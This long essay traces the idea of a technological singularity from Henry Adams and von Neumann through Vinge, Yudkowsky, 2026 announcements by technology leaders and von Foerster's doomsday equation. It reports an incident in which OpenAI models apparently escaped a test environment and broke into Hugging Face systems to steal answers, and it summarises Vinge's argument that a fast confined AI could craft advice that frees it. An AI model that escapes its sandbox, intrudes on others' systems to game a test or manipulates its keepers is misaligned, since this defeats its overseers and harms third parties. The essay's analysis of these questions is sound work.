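# The Technological Singularity and the Crash Without Brakes: Two Pictures of Runaway Change

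## Where the idea of a technological singularity came from

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technology changes so fast that human affairs as we know them cannot continue. People who expect it usually think that each advance makes the next one easier, so advances come faster until humans can no longer follow what is happening, let alone direct it. Some of them hope this runaway progress will free humanity from ageing, death and the other limits of the body. Other writers agree that technology is speeding up but compare it to a fast vehicle with no brakes. They expect a crash, meaning large, unintended harm that happens because people could not notice and respond to changes in time. The two pictures have mostly the same origins, and several people in this history held both at once.

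### The basic concepts

Both pictures start from growth that builds on itself. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage in each period, so that every doubling takes the same time (the doubling time). In a mid-1950s speech on defence in atomic war, the mathematician John von Neumann estimated that the overall capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, and pointed out that ten years of such growth make a thousandfold increase. Exponential growth has no special moment, because the past looks flat and the future steep from every point on the curve. A definite turning point requires something more, such as doublings that come faster and faster, or a threshold at which the process starts to behave differently.

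A superintelligence is a mind, artificial or otherwise, that far surpasses the most gifted humans. A feedback loop is a process whose output goes back in as an input, as in compound interest or a computer industry whose engineers use this year's machines to design next year's. The most important loop here is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that if each round yields enough improvement, the result would be an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-feeding rise in machine intelligence. The same kind of reasoning had been applied to coal sixty years earlier.

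### Henry Adams and the law of acceleration

Henry Adams, an American historian and a great-grandson of President John Adams, used the world's coal output to measure the speed of history in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography. He roughly estimated that the power people got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of this sixty-fourfold rise came from better engines, which by the end of the period got at least three times more power out of each ton than those of 1840 had. Adams then tested his law on ocean steamers. A traveller in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a ship with 30,000 horsepower, and he halved that figure for each earlier decade until he reached 234 horsepower for 1835. This test is weaker than it looks because the 234 is only what the law implies for 1835, and Adams named no actual ship to compare it with.

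For earlier centuries he had even less evidence. He suggested a doubling time of fifty or perhaps twenty-five years for the eighteenth century and, for convenience, carried the same rate back to 1400. The numbers are guesses, but if the doubling time fell from twenty-five years or more to ten, growth was faster than exponential.

Adams was unsure where this would lead. He predicted that every American who lived into the year 2000 would know how to control unlimited power, and would be "a sort of God" compared with any earlier creature. In the same chapter he described the new forces flinging a man about like "a runaway automobile", and himself as a timid old gentleman who never drove down the Champs Élysées without expecting an accident. He offered several analogies for how it might end and did not choose among them. The human mind might swing into a new equilibrium as a comet rounds the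 sun, burn up like a meteor, or reach a limit of growth like a plant. He thought the mind had so far always reacted successfully to new forces, but this time "it would need to jump".

Five years later, Adams tried to calculate when thought would reach the limit of its possibilities. In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" (1909), an essay in the collection *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he divided history into phases of thought and supposed that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the previous one. A religious phase of 90,000 years thus led to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would then last about seventeen and a half years, to 1917, and an "ethereal" phase of about four years would reach the limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran a century longer, the limit moved to about 2025.

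*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) draws attention to that later date, which looks uncanny beside recent forecasts. It should not impress anyone, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Adams counted in years. If he had counted in decades, the mechanical phase would have lasted 30 units and the electric phase about 5.5, ending in roughly 1955. Nothing in the rule favours years over decades. Adams himself treated such formulas as convenient fictions and allowed that a long stationary period might follow instead. By 1910 he was gloomier still. *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History* (Burich, 1987) recounts that he now based his theory on the irreversible dissipation of energy and offered the disorder of modern civilisation as evidence that the decay was well under way.

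### Von Neumann's remark and von Neumann's essay

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing who had also worked on nuclear weapons. Von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

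Later writers have relied on this sentence more than they should. Ulam was summarising a conversation. He gave no date for it and did not present the words as a quotation, although in the sentence before he quoted von Neumann directly on the worry that people might one day lose interest in science. When Ulam sent a draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, he warned that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. The sentence also does not mention intelligent machines. In complex analysis, a branch of mathematics that Ulam and von Neumann both knew well, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so erratically that it approaches no limit, not even an infinite one. The phrase may therefore have been about unpredictability more than speed, but one reported sentence is not enough evidence to be sure.

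Von Neumann's own essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, is a better guide to what he thought. *Fortune* published it in June 1955, in a series whose other contributors, according to The Free Press, mostly described a fabulous America of 1980. Von Neumann described a crisis, which he traced to the size of the planet. Industrial progress had always speeded up large operations. But human reaction times and habits change little, so people had used the extra speed mainly to cover more ground in the same time, and companies, states and armies had grown. This expansion had absorbed the strains of industrialisation since the mid-eighteenth century, but it had to stop once operations spanned the whole earth, which he thought they nearly did.

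After that, there would be no room for further acceleration. Von Neumann's main example was nuclear war, where he feared that even a minor invention could prove decisive before a defender could devise a countermeasure. The picture of the crash depends on this kind of delay, called a response lag, which is the time between the first sign of a danger and when a countermeasure takes effect. He also wrote that industrial carbon dioxide might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that deliberate control of the climate, which he expected within decades, would entangle nations more thoroughly than the threat of war had.

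He considered banning the most dangerous technologies but rejected the idea. Useful and harmful techniques were so closely connected that governments had managed to separate military science from open science for only perhaps half a decade at a time. Countries that broke a ban could gain a military advantage, so it would have to hold worldwide, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only in a world that had already solved its political problems. He thought people might accept such restraint only after the disasters they feared had happened. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He concluded that people would have to rely on a long sequence of small, correct decisions, and noted that humanity had come through similar tests before.

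In the essay, von Neumann presents computers as tools for planning and control, never as rivals to their makers. Later writers credit him with naming the singularity, but the argument he published is much closer to the crash without brakes. His forecasts of disaster had a mixed record. Ulam admired the ones about the Second World War, but noted that von Neumann was wrong to think, after the war, that another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once.

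### Vernor Vinge

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematical sciences at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, first tied the word "singularity" to superhuman minds in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. His web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He believed that the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. Fisher and Severini call Vinge's the first published claim that the singularity was inevitable, and note that he thought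 nobody could yet predict the technical route to it.

In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters skip millions of years inside stasis fields, which suspend time for anyone within them, and emerge with a murder to solve on an Earth where the rest of humanity is gone. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the book implies that the singularity happened while they were in stasis. Vinge leaves the matter open, and in an afterword he called a clean vanishing of the human race very unlikely. *Murder in deep time* (2009), a review on the publisher Tor's website, credits the novel with introducing the idea. That can be true only among novels, because the *Omni* piece is three years older.

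Most later discussion goes back to a paper that Vinge gave in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single such entity.
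- The links between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his estimate of the timing mainly on hardware's steady improvement. An acquaintance had teased AI enthusiasts for spending the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

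Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that change would be fast. Animals can often adapt no faster than natural selection works, but humans can try out actions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such trials at far higher speeds would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals, and would create still more intelligent successors at shrinking intervals. He called this "an exponential runaway", though shrinking intervals would make it faster than exponential. He considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he foresaw only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would follow the singularity.

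Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity would never happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, he expected hardware progress to flatten early in the new century because engineers would be unable to automate ever more complex design work. The world would then enter a golden age that was also an end of progress. But he argued that if the singularity could happen, it would, because automation brings such economic and military advantages that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Von Neumann had raised almost the same objection to bans, but he described conditions under which one might hold. Vinge thought progress would continue even if every government were terrified of the outcome. His only example of such a law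 comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, so his claim rests on a general view of competition rather than on a record of failed bans.

He did not trust confinement either. A mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have what felt to it like years to devise helpful advice that would also set it free. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe, he argued, would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

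Vinge thought human extinction was possible, and perhaps not the most frightening outcome, since minds equivalent to ours might live on as specialised components of larger machines. But because people would start the process, he thought even small choices at the outset could make the outcome less hostile, although he conceded that the right choices might not be obvious. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces would be safer than building AI, but by the end he was unsure. An informal reviewer had warned him that amplification would create a sinister elite, and he suspected that a creature designed from scratch might be gentler than one with an evolved taste for deadly competition. Even the best case troubled him, because an immortal mind has to grow or end up repeating itself, and a mind that grows enough may feel little fellowship with the person it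 used to be.

### From science fiction to institutes and companies

*Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version of the paper in the winter of 1993. In a 1995 *Wired* article, Vinge explained that he used the word "singularity" because everything beyond it is unknowable. By then, people who meant to act on the idea were already picking it up from novels. The transhumanist philosopher Max More, an early reader, writes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that he read *Marooned in Realtime* in May 1989. Novelists also kept using the idea, including Charles Stross in *Singularity Sky* (2003) and *Accelerando* (2005).

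Fisher and Severini describe a self-conscious "Singularitarian" movement that formed in these years, partly around the exponential trend in computer hardware. They find three mechanisms in Vinge's 1993 paper: accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage. Vinge had not used the argument from competition in 1983. People who believe that superintelligence is coming, and that the first to build it will gain enormously, have a reason to hurry, so their belief adds to the competitive pressure Vinge described.

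Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to work on advanced AI. It held an annual Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave the idea of a singularity its most hopeful form, announced Singularity University with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis in 2009 and later went to work at Google. Vinge left open whether a singularity would happen. In 2007 he gave a talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" to the Long Now Foundation, whose co-founder Stewart Brand had written uneasily around the turn of the century about accelerating technology.

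The movement's vocabulary went out of fashion, in part because critics thought it sounded religious, though Fisher and Severini argue that many of its assumptions survived in the work of AI researchers who avoided the word "singularity". Company leaders have since brought the word back. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, and in July 2026, within the period Vinge had predicted, he said that the singularity had arrived.

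## Four meanings of "singularity", tested on the claim that it has begun

Altman was one of several technology leaders who announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun or was close. It is hard to tell whether they were right, because people use the word to mean quite different things. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) found nine meanings in the literature and noted that many writers, including Vinge, used several at once. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) collected sixteen, left the seventeenth for readers to fill in, and concluded that nobody really knows what the singularity is. *The technological singularity definition* (2016) reported that the conflicts between accounts have made some people doubt that the term means anything.

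Most of what people said about the singularity in 2026 used one of four meanings of the word. A person can consistently believe that it has happened in one sense and will never happen in another.

### The four senses

In the mathematical sense, a singularity is a date at which some quantity in a model becomes infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, but growth can if each doubling takes less time than the last. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* gives a small example, using figures compiled by Forbes for the gaps between Anthropic's frontier models: 444 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, then 186 days, then 73. Each gap is about 40 per cent of the one before. If that pattern had continued, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within about another seven weeks. In fact the gaps averaged roughly 60 days during 2026. Nobody could observe an infinite quantity,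 so evidence could show at most that the data followed such a curve until very near its final date. Sandberg thought that few people, if any, found infinite progress plausible. He regretted that critics had dismissed the whole subject as physically impossible, as if every singularity had to be of this kind.

In the horizon sense, a singularity is a date that people living before it cannot see past. Vinge meant this when he wrote of a point where "our old models must be discarded". The definition must specify who is predicting, what they are predicting and how far ahead. Astronomers, for example, can predict eclipses that will happen after any social upheaval. A fair test would score five-year forecasts on the same kind of question, such as what computers will be able to do, and check whether their accuracy fell each year until they did no better than chance.

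In the explosion sense, a singularity is Good's intelligence explosion, in which each round of AI-made improvement sets off a bigger or faster one. Showing that this had happened would take evidence that AI was improving faster and faster, and that the cause was AI's own work rather than extra money, chips and researchers. *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three possible feedback loops. Better software might be enough by itself, or AI might also have to improve chip technology, or even chip production, which has the longest delays because it requires new factories. An explosion in software alone would therefore mean that progress kept accelerating on the same stock of chips.

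Superintelligence could also arrive without any explosion. In the simplest of Sandberg's models, machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below the human level and eventually passes it. People barely notice differences between machines far less intelligent than they are, so the last stretch looks like a sudden leap, although progress has not sped up.

In the acceleration sense, change keeps getting faster without a break. Growth at a constant percentage qualifies, since the same percentage of a larger total is a larger amount. Kurzweil's well-known definition, which Danaylov quotes, is close to this. It describes a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. The acceleration sense is the easiest to confirm and the least informative, because Henry Adams's coal figures already showed acceleration in 1904. It also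 gives the singularity no starting date, so anyone who uses it to claim that the singularity began this year needs to explain what was different last year.

Several of Sandberg's meanings fall outside these four. Some writers use "singularity" to mean a shift to a new form of organisation, as when posthumans succeed humanity. Others mean the moment when growth is fastest and starts to slow, which is almost the opposite of runaway growth. The word has also meant what Sandberg calls a complexity disaster, in which denser connections bring greater benefits but make the whole system less stable, until a crisis forces it to work differently. That kind of breakdown is very close to the picture of the crash.

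### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that mixing the meanings led people into contradictions. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he sorted singularity thinkers into three schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and a "strong claim". The schools match all the senses above except the mathematical one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
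| Accelerating Change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. |
| Event Horizon (Vernor Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind, and much stranger than most science fiction. | Nobody can know what a smarter mind would do, so the future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable. |
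| Intelligence Explosion (I. J. Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds will be better at making minds that are smarter still. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it reaches physical limits. |

The core claims support one another, and plenty of people hold all of them, but the strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to make a prediction for 2099. If the strong horizon claim is true, nobody can make such a prediction. If the strong explosion claim is true, the predicted progress is much too slow, because research would run at the speed of transistors once machines were doing it. These two strong claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell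 this out, because anyone who says that intelligence will surge to its physical limits is predicting what lies beyond the horizon.

The strong versions of I. J. Good's and Kurzweil's claims therefore cannot both be right, and a speaker who combines Kurzweil's dates, Vinge's mystery and Good's mechanism has an inconsistent position. The strong horizon claim is also doubtful, because people who know what a smarter mind is trying to achieve can sometimes predict where it will end up, even if they have no idea how it will get there. Yudkowsky illustrates the horizon claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To predict Deep Blue's moves, you would have to play as well as it did. But a spectator who could not guess a single move could still have safely bet that Deep Blue would beat them.

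Yudkowsky also complained about definitions with no argument attached. An old FAQ from the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition. Danaylov objects to the sorting itself, arguing that Vinge belongs in the explosion school as much as in the horizon school. He is right about the 1993 paper, which describes both the shrinking intervals between successors and the horizon.

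### Farming, printing and the receding horizon

If a singularity is only a point that earlier people could not see past, there have been several. The people who first planted grain, some twelve thousand years ago, could not have foreseen cities, taxes or writing. People did record what they expected from printing, but they expected the wrong things. *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, gives the example of the Catholic Church, which thought the press would help it print more Bibles and indulgences (certificates that reduced the punishment for sins). It did, but about sixty years later printers also spread Martin Luther's attack on indulgences across Germany, and the Western Church split. People had also compared the pictures in the new books with those in manuscripts, when the important thing was the text.

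Vinge's singularity is supposed to be worse than this. The Reformation surprised people, but they could understand it once it had happened, and a Neolithic farmer could probably have understood taxes if someone had explained them patiently. Vinge thought that even the people living in a world run by superhuman minds would be unable to understand it. By that standard, his singularity had not begun by the summer of 2026. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra. Shivam reports that mathematicians who had not found the counterexample themselves checked it and could see that it was right.

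It is also unclear whether anyone could ever reach such a horizon. The visible horizon recedes as a walker approaches it, and the limit of prediction can recede in the same way. If people can always see ten years ahead, that limit is always ten years away. Early farmers knew nothing of the next thousand years, but each generation could foresee the next harvest about as well as their parents had, so none arrived at an unpredictable present.

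The horizon can arrive only if the distance to it shrinks. It may have shrunk between farming, whose surprises took thousands of years to appear, and printing, whose surprises took decades, but two cases are weak evidence of a trend. Vinge's estimates also moved closer. In the 1983 piece, he said that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In 1993 he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. These are one novelist's judgements, not measurements. The useful test for 2026 is whether careful people's forecasts had started to fail sooner than they used to, and hardly anyone who announced the singularity offered evidence that they had.

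### What the technology leaders said in 2026

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was the most cautious. In May he said that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity" and, according to Shivam, described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. HotNews.ro's *Șeful OpenAI spune că am ajuns în „singularitatea* adds that he thought AI might be a hundred times as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. So Hassabis put the singularity in the future and was mostly predicting how large it will be.

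Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July. He had already said much the same in January, according to The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*. Shivam treats the July post as an endorsement of Altman, but Altman's interview came out three days later. Musk's sentence doesn't define the term, and Yudkowsky's complaint applies to it because it has no consequences that anyone could check.

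Altman's remark, "We're now, like, in the singularity", appeared on the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) presented this as a claim that AI had reached the threshold at which it can improve itself. But in the words ABC News quotes, Altman expresses excitement that an idea from lunch-table jokes had become real, and he does not mention self-improvement. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that he said in the same interview that AI had been moving along an exponential curve and that no single moment stood out as the tipping point. This is the acceleration sense of "singularity", which has no threshold. Many of the people who disagreed with Altman were disputing a definition that reporters had supplied.

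Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, dated the beginning of the singularity to 1 January 2026 in their August letter to investors. Primack and Lawler (2026) first reported the letter in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*. The Collisons admitted that the term was vague and perhaps overused, according to The Free Press Journal. They pointed to a significant shift in long-term trends, including a sharp rise in the rate at which people were starting companies, and said that the world was becoming harder to predict. Patrick Collison had already used the date on 29 April, when he told a Stripe conference that it was day 119. But on stage with Altman that day, he said that Stripe had "kind of arbitrarily decided" on 1 January (*Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison*, 2026).

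The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026) reads the letter as claiming an economic turning point without superintelligence. This seems right, and it gives the Collisons' singularity a fifth meaning, accelerating change with a break in it. Stripe is well placed to notice such a break because more than five million businesses use it, but it is also unusually exposed to the AI boom. Its customers include 88 per cent of the companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading AI firms, and the letter came with the news that Stripe was buying OpenRouter, which sells access to AI models, for a reported price of more than $7 billion. Stripe's revenue grew by 41 per cent in the first half of the year. At that rate it doubles in about two years, which is excellent for a large company but still ordinary exponential growth.

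Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, defines the singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so drastically that humans find it hard to keep up, and says it is here. He had better evidence than anyone else on this list. People had used AI to propose solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, and in many cases the core insights came from the AI. Researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and AI systems could run laboratory equipment remotely. Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

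This is strong evidence that AI can do research at the frontier, but it is not enough to meet Clark's definition, which is about the pace of progress overall. He said that research productivity had been falling for half a century while the number of researchers grew. He did not claim that this had already reversed, but said that science as a whole *will* speed up in the coming years. By his own definition, then, the singularity had only partly arrived, because AI could do frontier research but had not yet sped up progress overall. In his introduction to the printed lecture, he writes more mildly of its "early stages".

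Clark was not announcing a full intelligence explosion either. At a June event recorded by Wisdom of Crowds, he said that recursive self-improvement might arrive this decade, and named 2028 when pressed. In October he said only that AI was contributing to its own development. He called the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" but spent it telling economists what to expect, which seems inconsistent with Vinge's sense of a horizon beyond which the future can't be predicted.

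### Altman's answers, from "The Gentle Singularity" to December 2026

Altman has given several different accounts of how close the singularity is. In his essay "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. Shivam points to a more careful passage in the essay, where Altman describes a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and says that it is not the same as an AI system updating its own code completely autonomously.

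He also forecast that AI systems would produce novel scientific insights by 2026 and that robots would commonly do physical tasks in the real world by 2027. The forecast for 2026 came true, as Clark's examples from mathematics show. Someone who had passed a prediction horizon in 2025 should not have been able to predict so accurately what would happen next. Altman may have been thinking of the other property of an event horizon in physics, that nothing can come back after crossing it. In that case he meant that nobody could now call off AI development, which is a claim more about politics and competition than about prediction.

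In April 2026 he told Collison that it felt as if "we are somehow in the takeoff", and accepted day 119 as a reasonable enough guess. In July he said he was in the singularity. Then, around the beginning of December, he said on the podcast *The a16z Show* that we are on the "eve of the singularity", according to VICE's *What Is ‘The Singularity’ and Should You Be Afraid?*. If he meant this literally, he had moved the singularity from the present to the future in a little over four months, while AI became more capable.

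The most likely explanation is that Altman was using the word for something bigger. On 30 November he had posted on X that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes him saying society would "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Someone thinking about machines vastly beyond human understanding will naturally see the present as the time before they arrive. But VICE quotes only the short phrase, and he may have been speaking loosely, as he seems to have been in July.

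### The replies

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's July remark, and Shivam reports their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, did not believe the threshold had been met and did not think Altman believed it either. He pointed to Altman's forecast, made a month earlier, that AI might do a "significant fraction" of the company's research by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as people do.

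These replies use "singularity" in the explosion sense, which explains most of their dispute with Altman. Bostrom's "first stirrings" and Altman's "larval version" describe nearly the same state of affairs. Russell's objection relies on Altman's own timetable, which Clark's date of 2028 also fits. So they roughly agree about how far machines had automated AI research, but disagree about whether to call it the singularity. Yampolskiy and Clark also differ over the word, since Clark defines the singularity as a kind of rapid progress and Yampolskiy says rapid progress is not enough.

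Bostrom also compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where you may not be able to tell from the inside that you have crossed the horizon. I think this concedes too much to people who announce that the singularity has begun, and it may not be true even of the horizon sense. An intelligence explosion would leave measurable traces while it was happening, and Bostrom himself named a missing ability that anyone can look for.

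Other replies were about control. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, agreed with Altman because of an incident that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier. During an internal security test, OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers. For Barrat, this showed that AI had "slipped from our control". Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto argued that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they display comes from the people who set their objectives. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge similarly said that throughout the break-in the models were pursuing the score they had been told to maximise. Neither argument settles whether a singularity has begun, because an intelligence explosion does not require machines with wishes of their own, and a machine can do serious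 damage outside human control without such an explosion.

Some of the disagreements are about facts. The Collisons believe that long-term trends bent around the start of 2026, while in July Altman described a single exponential curve with no special moment. In April he had been closer to the Collisons, saying that the models seemed to have hit some threshold around the turn of the year. METR, a nonprofit, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete at least half the time. According to Shivam, this rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling about every three months, but the two endpoints fit a smooth exponential as well as a sudden bend, so only the measurements in between could distinguish them.

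Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagrees with Hassabis and Clark about what comes next. He said in March that human-level AI had effectively been achieved, yet HotNews.ro reports that he dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative. Clark's forecast is the easiest of these to test. If he is right, the number of researchers needed for a given advance should start to fall after rising for fifty years, including in fields well beyond mathematics and software.

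## When growth reaches infinity in a finite time

A singularity in the mathematical sense comes out of an equation, so it is possible to say exactly what produces one. Let A be a quantity whose growth depends on its own size, such as a population or the ability of an AI system. The usual model is

dA/dt = kA^r

where dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines the kind of growth. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, which gives exponential growth. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, and A reaches infinity at a fixed date. This is hyperbolic growth.

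Suppose that r is 2, A starts at 1, and k is 0.1, with time in years. A grows at 10 per cent a year at first, and at 20 per cent by the time it reaches 2. The first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. A reaches 10 at year 9 and 100 at year 9.9. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into ten years, and A is infinite at year 10. An exponential with the same starting value and growth rate reaches only 2.7 by then. The table gives results for other values of r with the same starting point.

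| Exponent r | Kind of growth | Level at year 10 | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | 2.00 | Never |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 2.25 | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.72 | Never |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 2.87 | Year 100 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | Infinite | Year 10 |

In the row for 1.1, the value after ten years is only about 5 per cent above the exponential, and the two would be hard to tell apart in slightly noisy data. Yet it reaches infinity at year 100, when the exponential is at about 22,000.

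Like Sandberg, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). The model must stop being true before the date when it reaches infinity. A hyperbola can still be useful until the model fails, just as an exponential can describe the early growth of bacteria that will eventually run out of food.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

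"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" is the best-known forecast of this kind. Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetics researcher at the University of Illinois, published it in *Science* in 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They began with the biologists' usual picture, in which fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space and so multiply more slowly as the bottle fills. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies, can talk to one another and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive, and its percentage growth rate might rise with its size.

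They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years, and obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In the terms of the first equation, r is about 2.01. The formula missed the 24 estimates by roughly 7 per cent on average. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way, so the exact day meant nothing. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that it was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

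The formula gives 2.8 billion people for the start of 1960, when the actual population was about 3.0 billion. For the start of 2020 it gives about 27 billion, but the actual population was about 7.8 billion. By then the formula also required the population to double in about three and a half years, so every woman of childbearing age would have had to have more than one baby a year.

Sources differ by decades on when the formula failed. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), growth began to depart from the blow-up pattern within a few years of von Foerster's paper. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says that the population fell behind the forecast from about 1993. Both can be right, because the first date is for the growth rate and the second is for the total population. In the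 Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen remarks that von Foerster's picture was correct just when it stopped being correct. Under the formula, the growth rate had to climb from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. The real rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the early 1960s and then fell.

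This didn't show in the total for another thirty years, because the population had been running ahead of the formula. In 1975 there were about 4.1 billion people, compared with the formula's 3.6 billion. As late as 1987, Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an October 2026 essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who points out that the hyperbola did better than conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s. So a forecast can keep looking successful long after the mechanism behind it has failed. For someone checking for a singularity, the growth rate is more useful than the total because it changes first.

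The mechanism failed because people did not respond to prosperity as the formula assumed. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that the population had exploded because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because parents were having more babies. Once more children survived, and as contraception spread and people moved to cities, families chose to have fewer children. Cooperation kept improving human life, as von Foerster had expected, but past a certain point the improvement lowered the growth rate.

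Birchenall thinks that von Foerster mistook the conditions of one period for permanent ones. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replies that von Foerster never expected doomsday and was making a point about self-regulation. The last pages of von Foerster's paper support Rocha. There, von Foerster calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, and estimates that this would mean cutting the birth rate to about half. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, though mostly because of individual families' decisions. But Birchenall's criticism still applies to anyone who takes the curve as a forecast, as textbooks did for decades.

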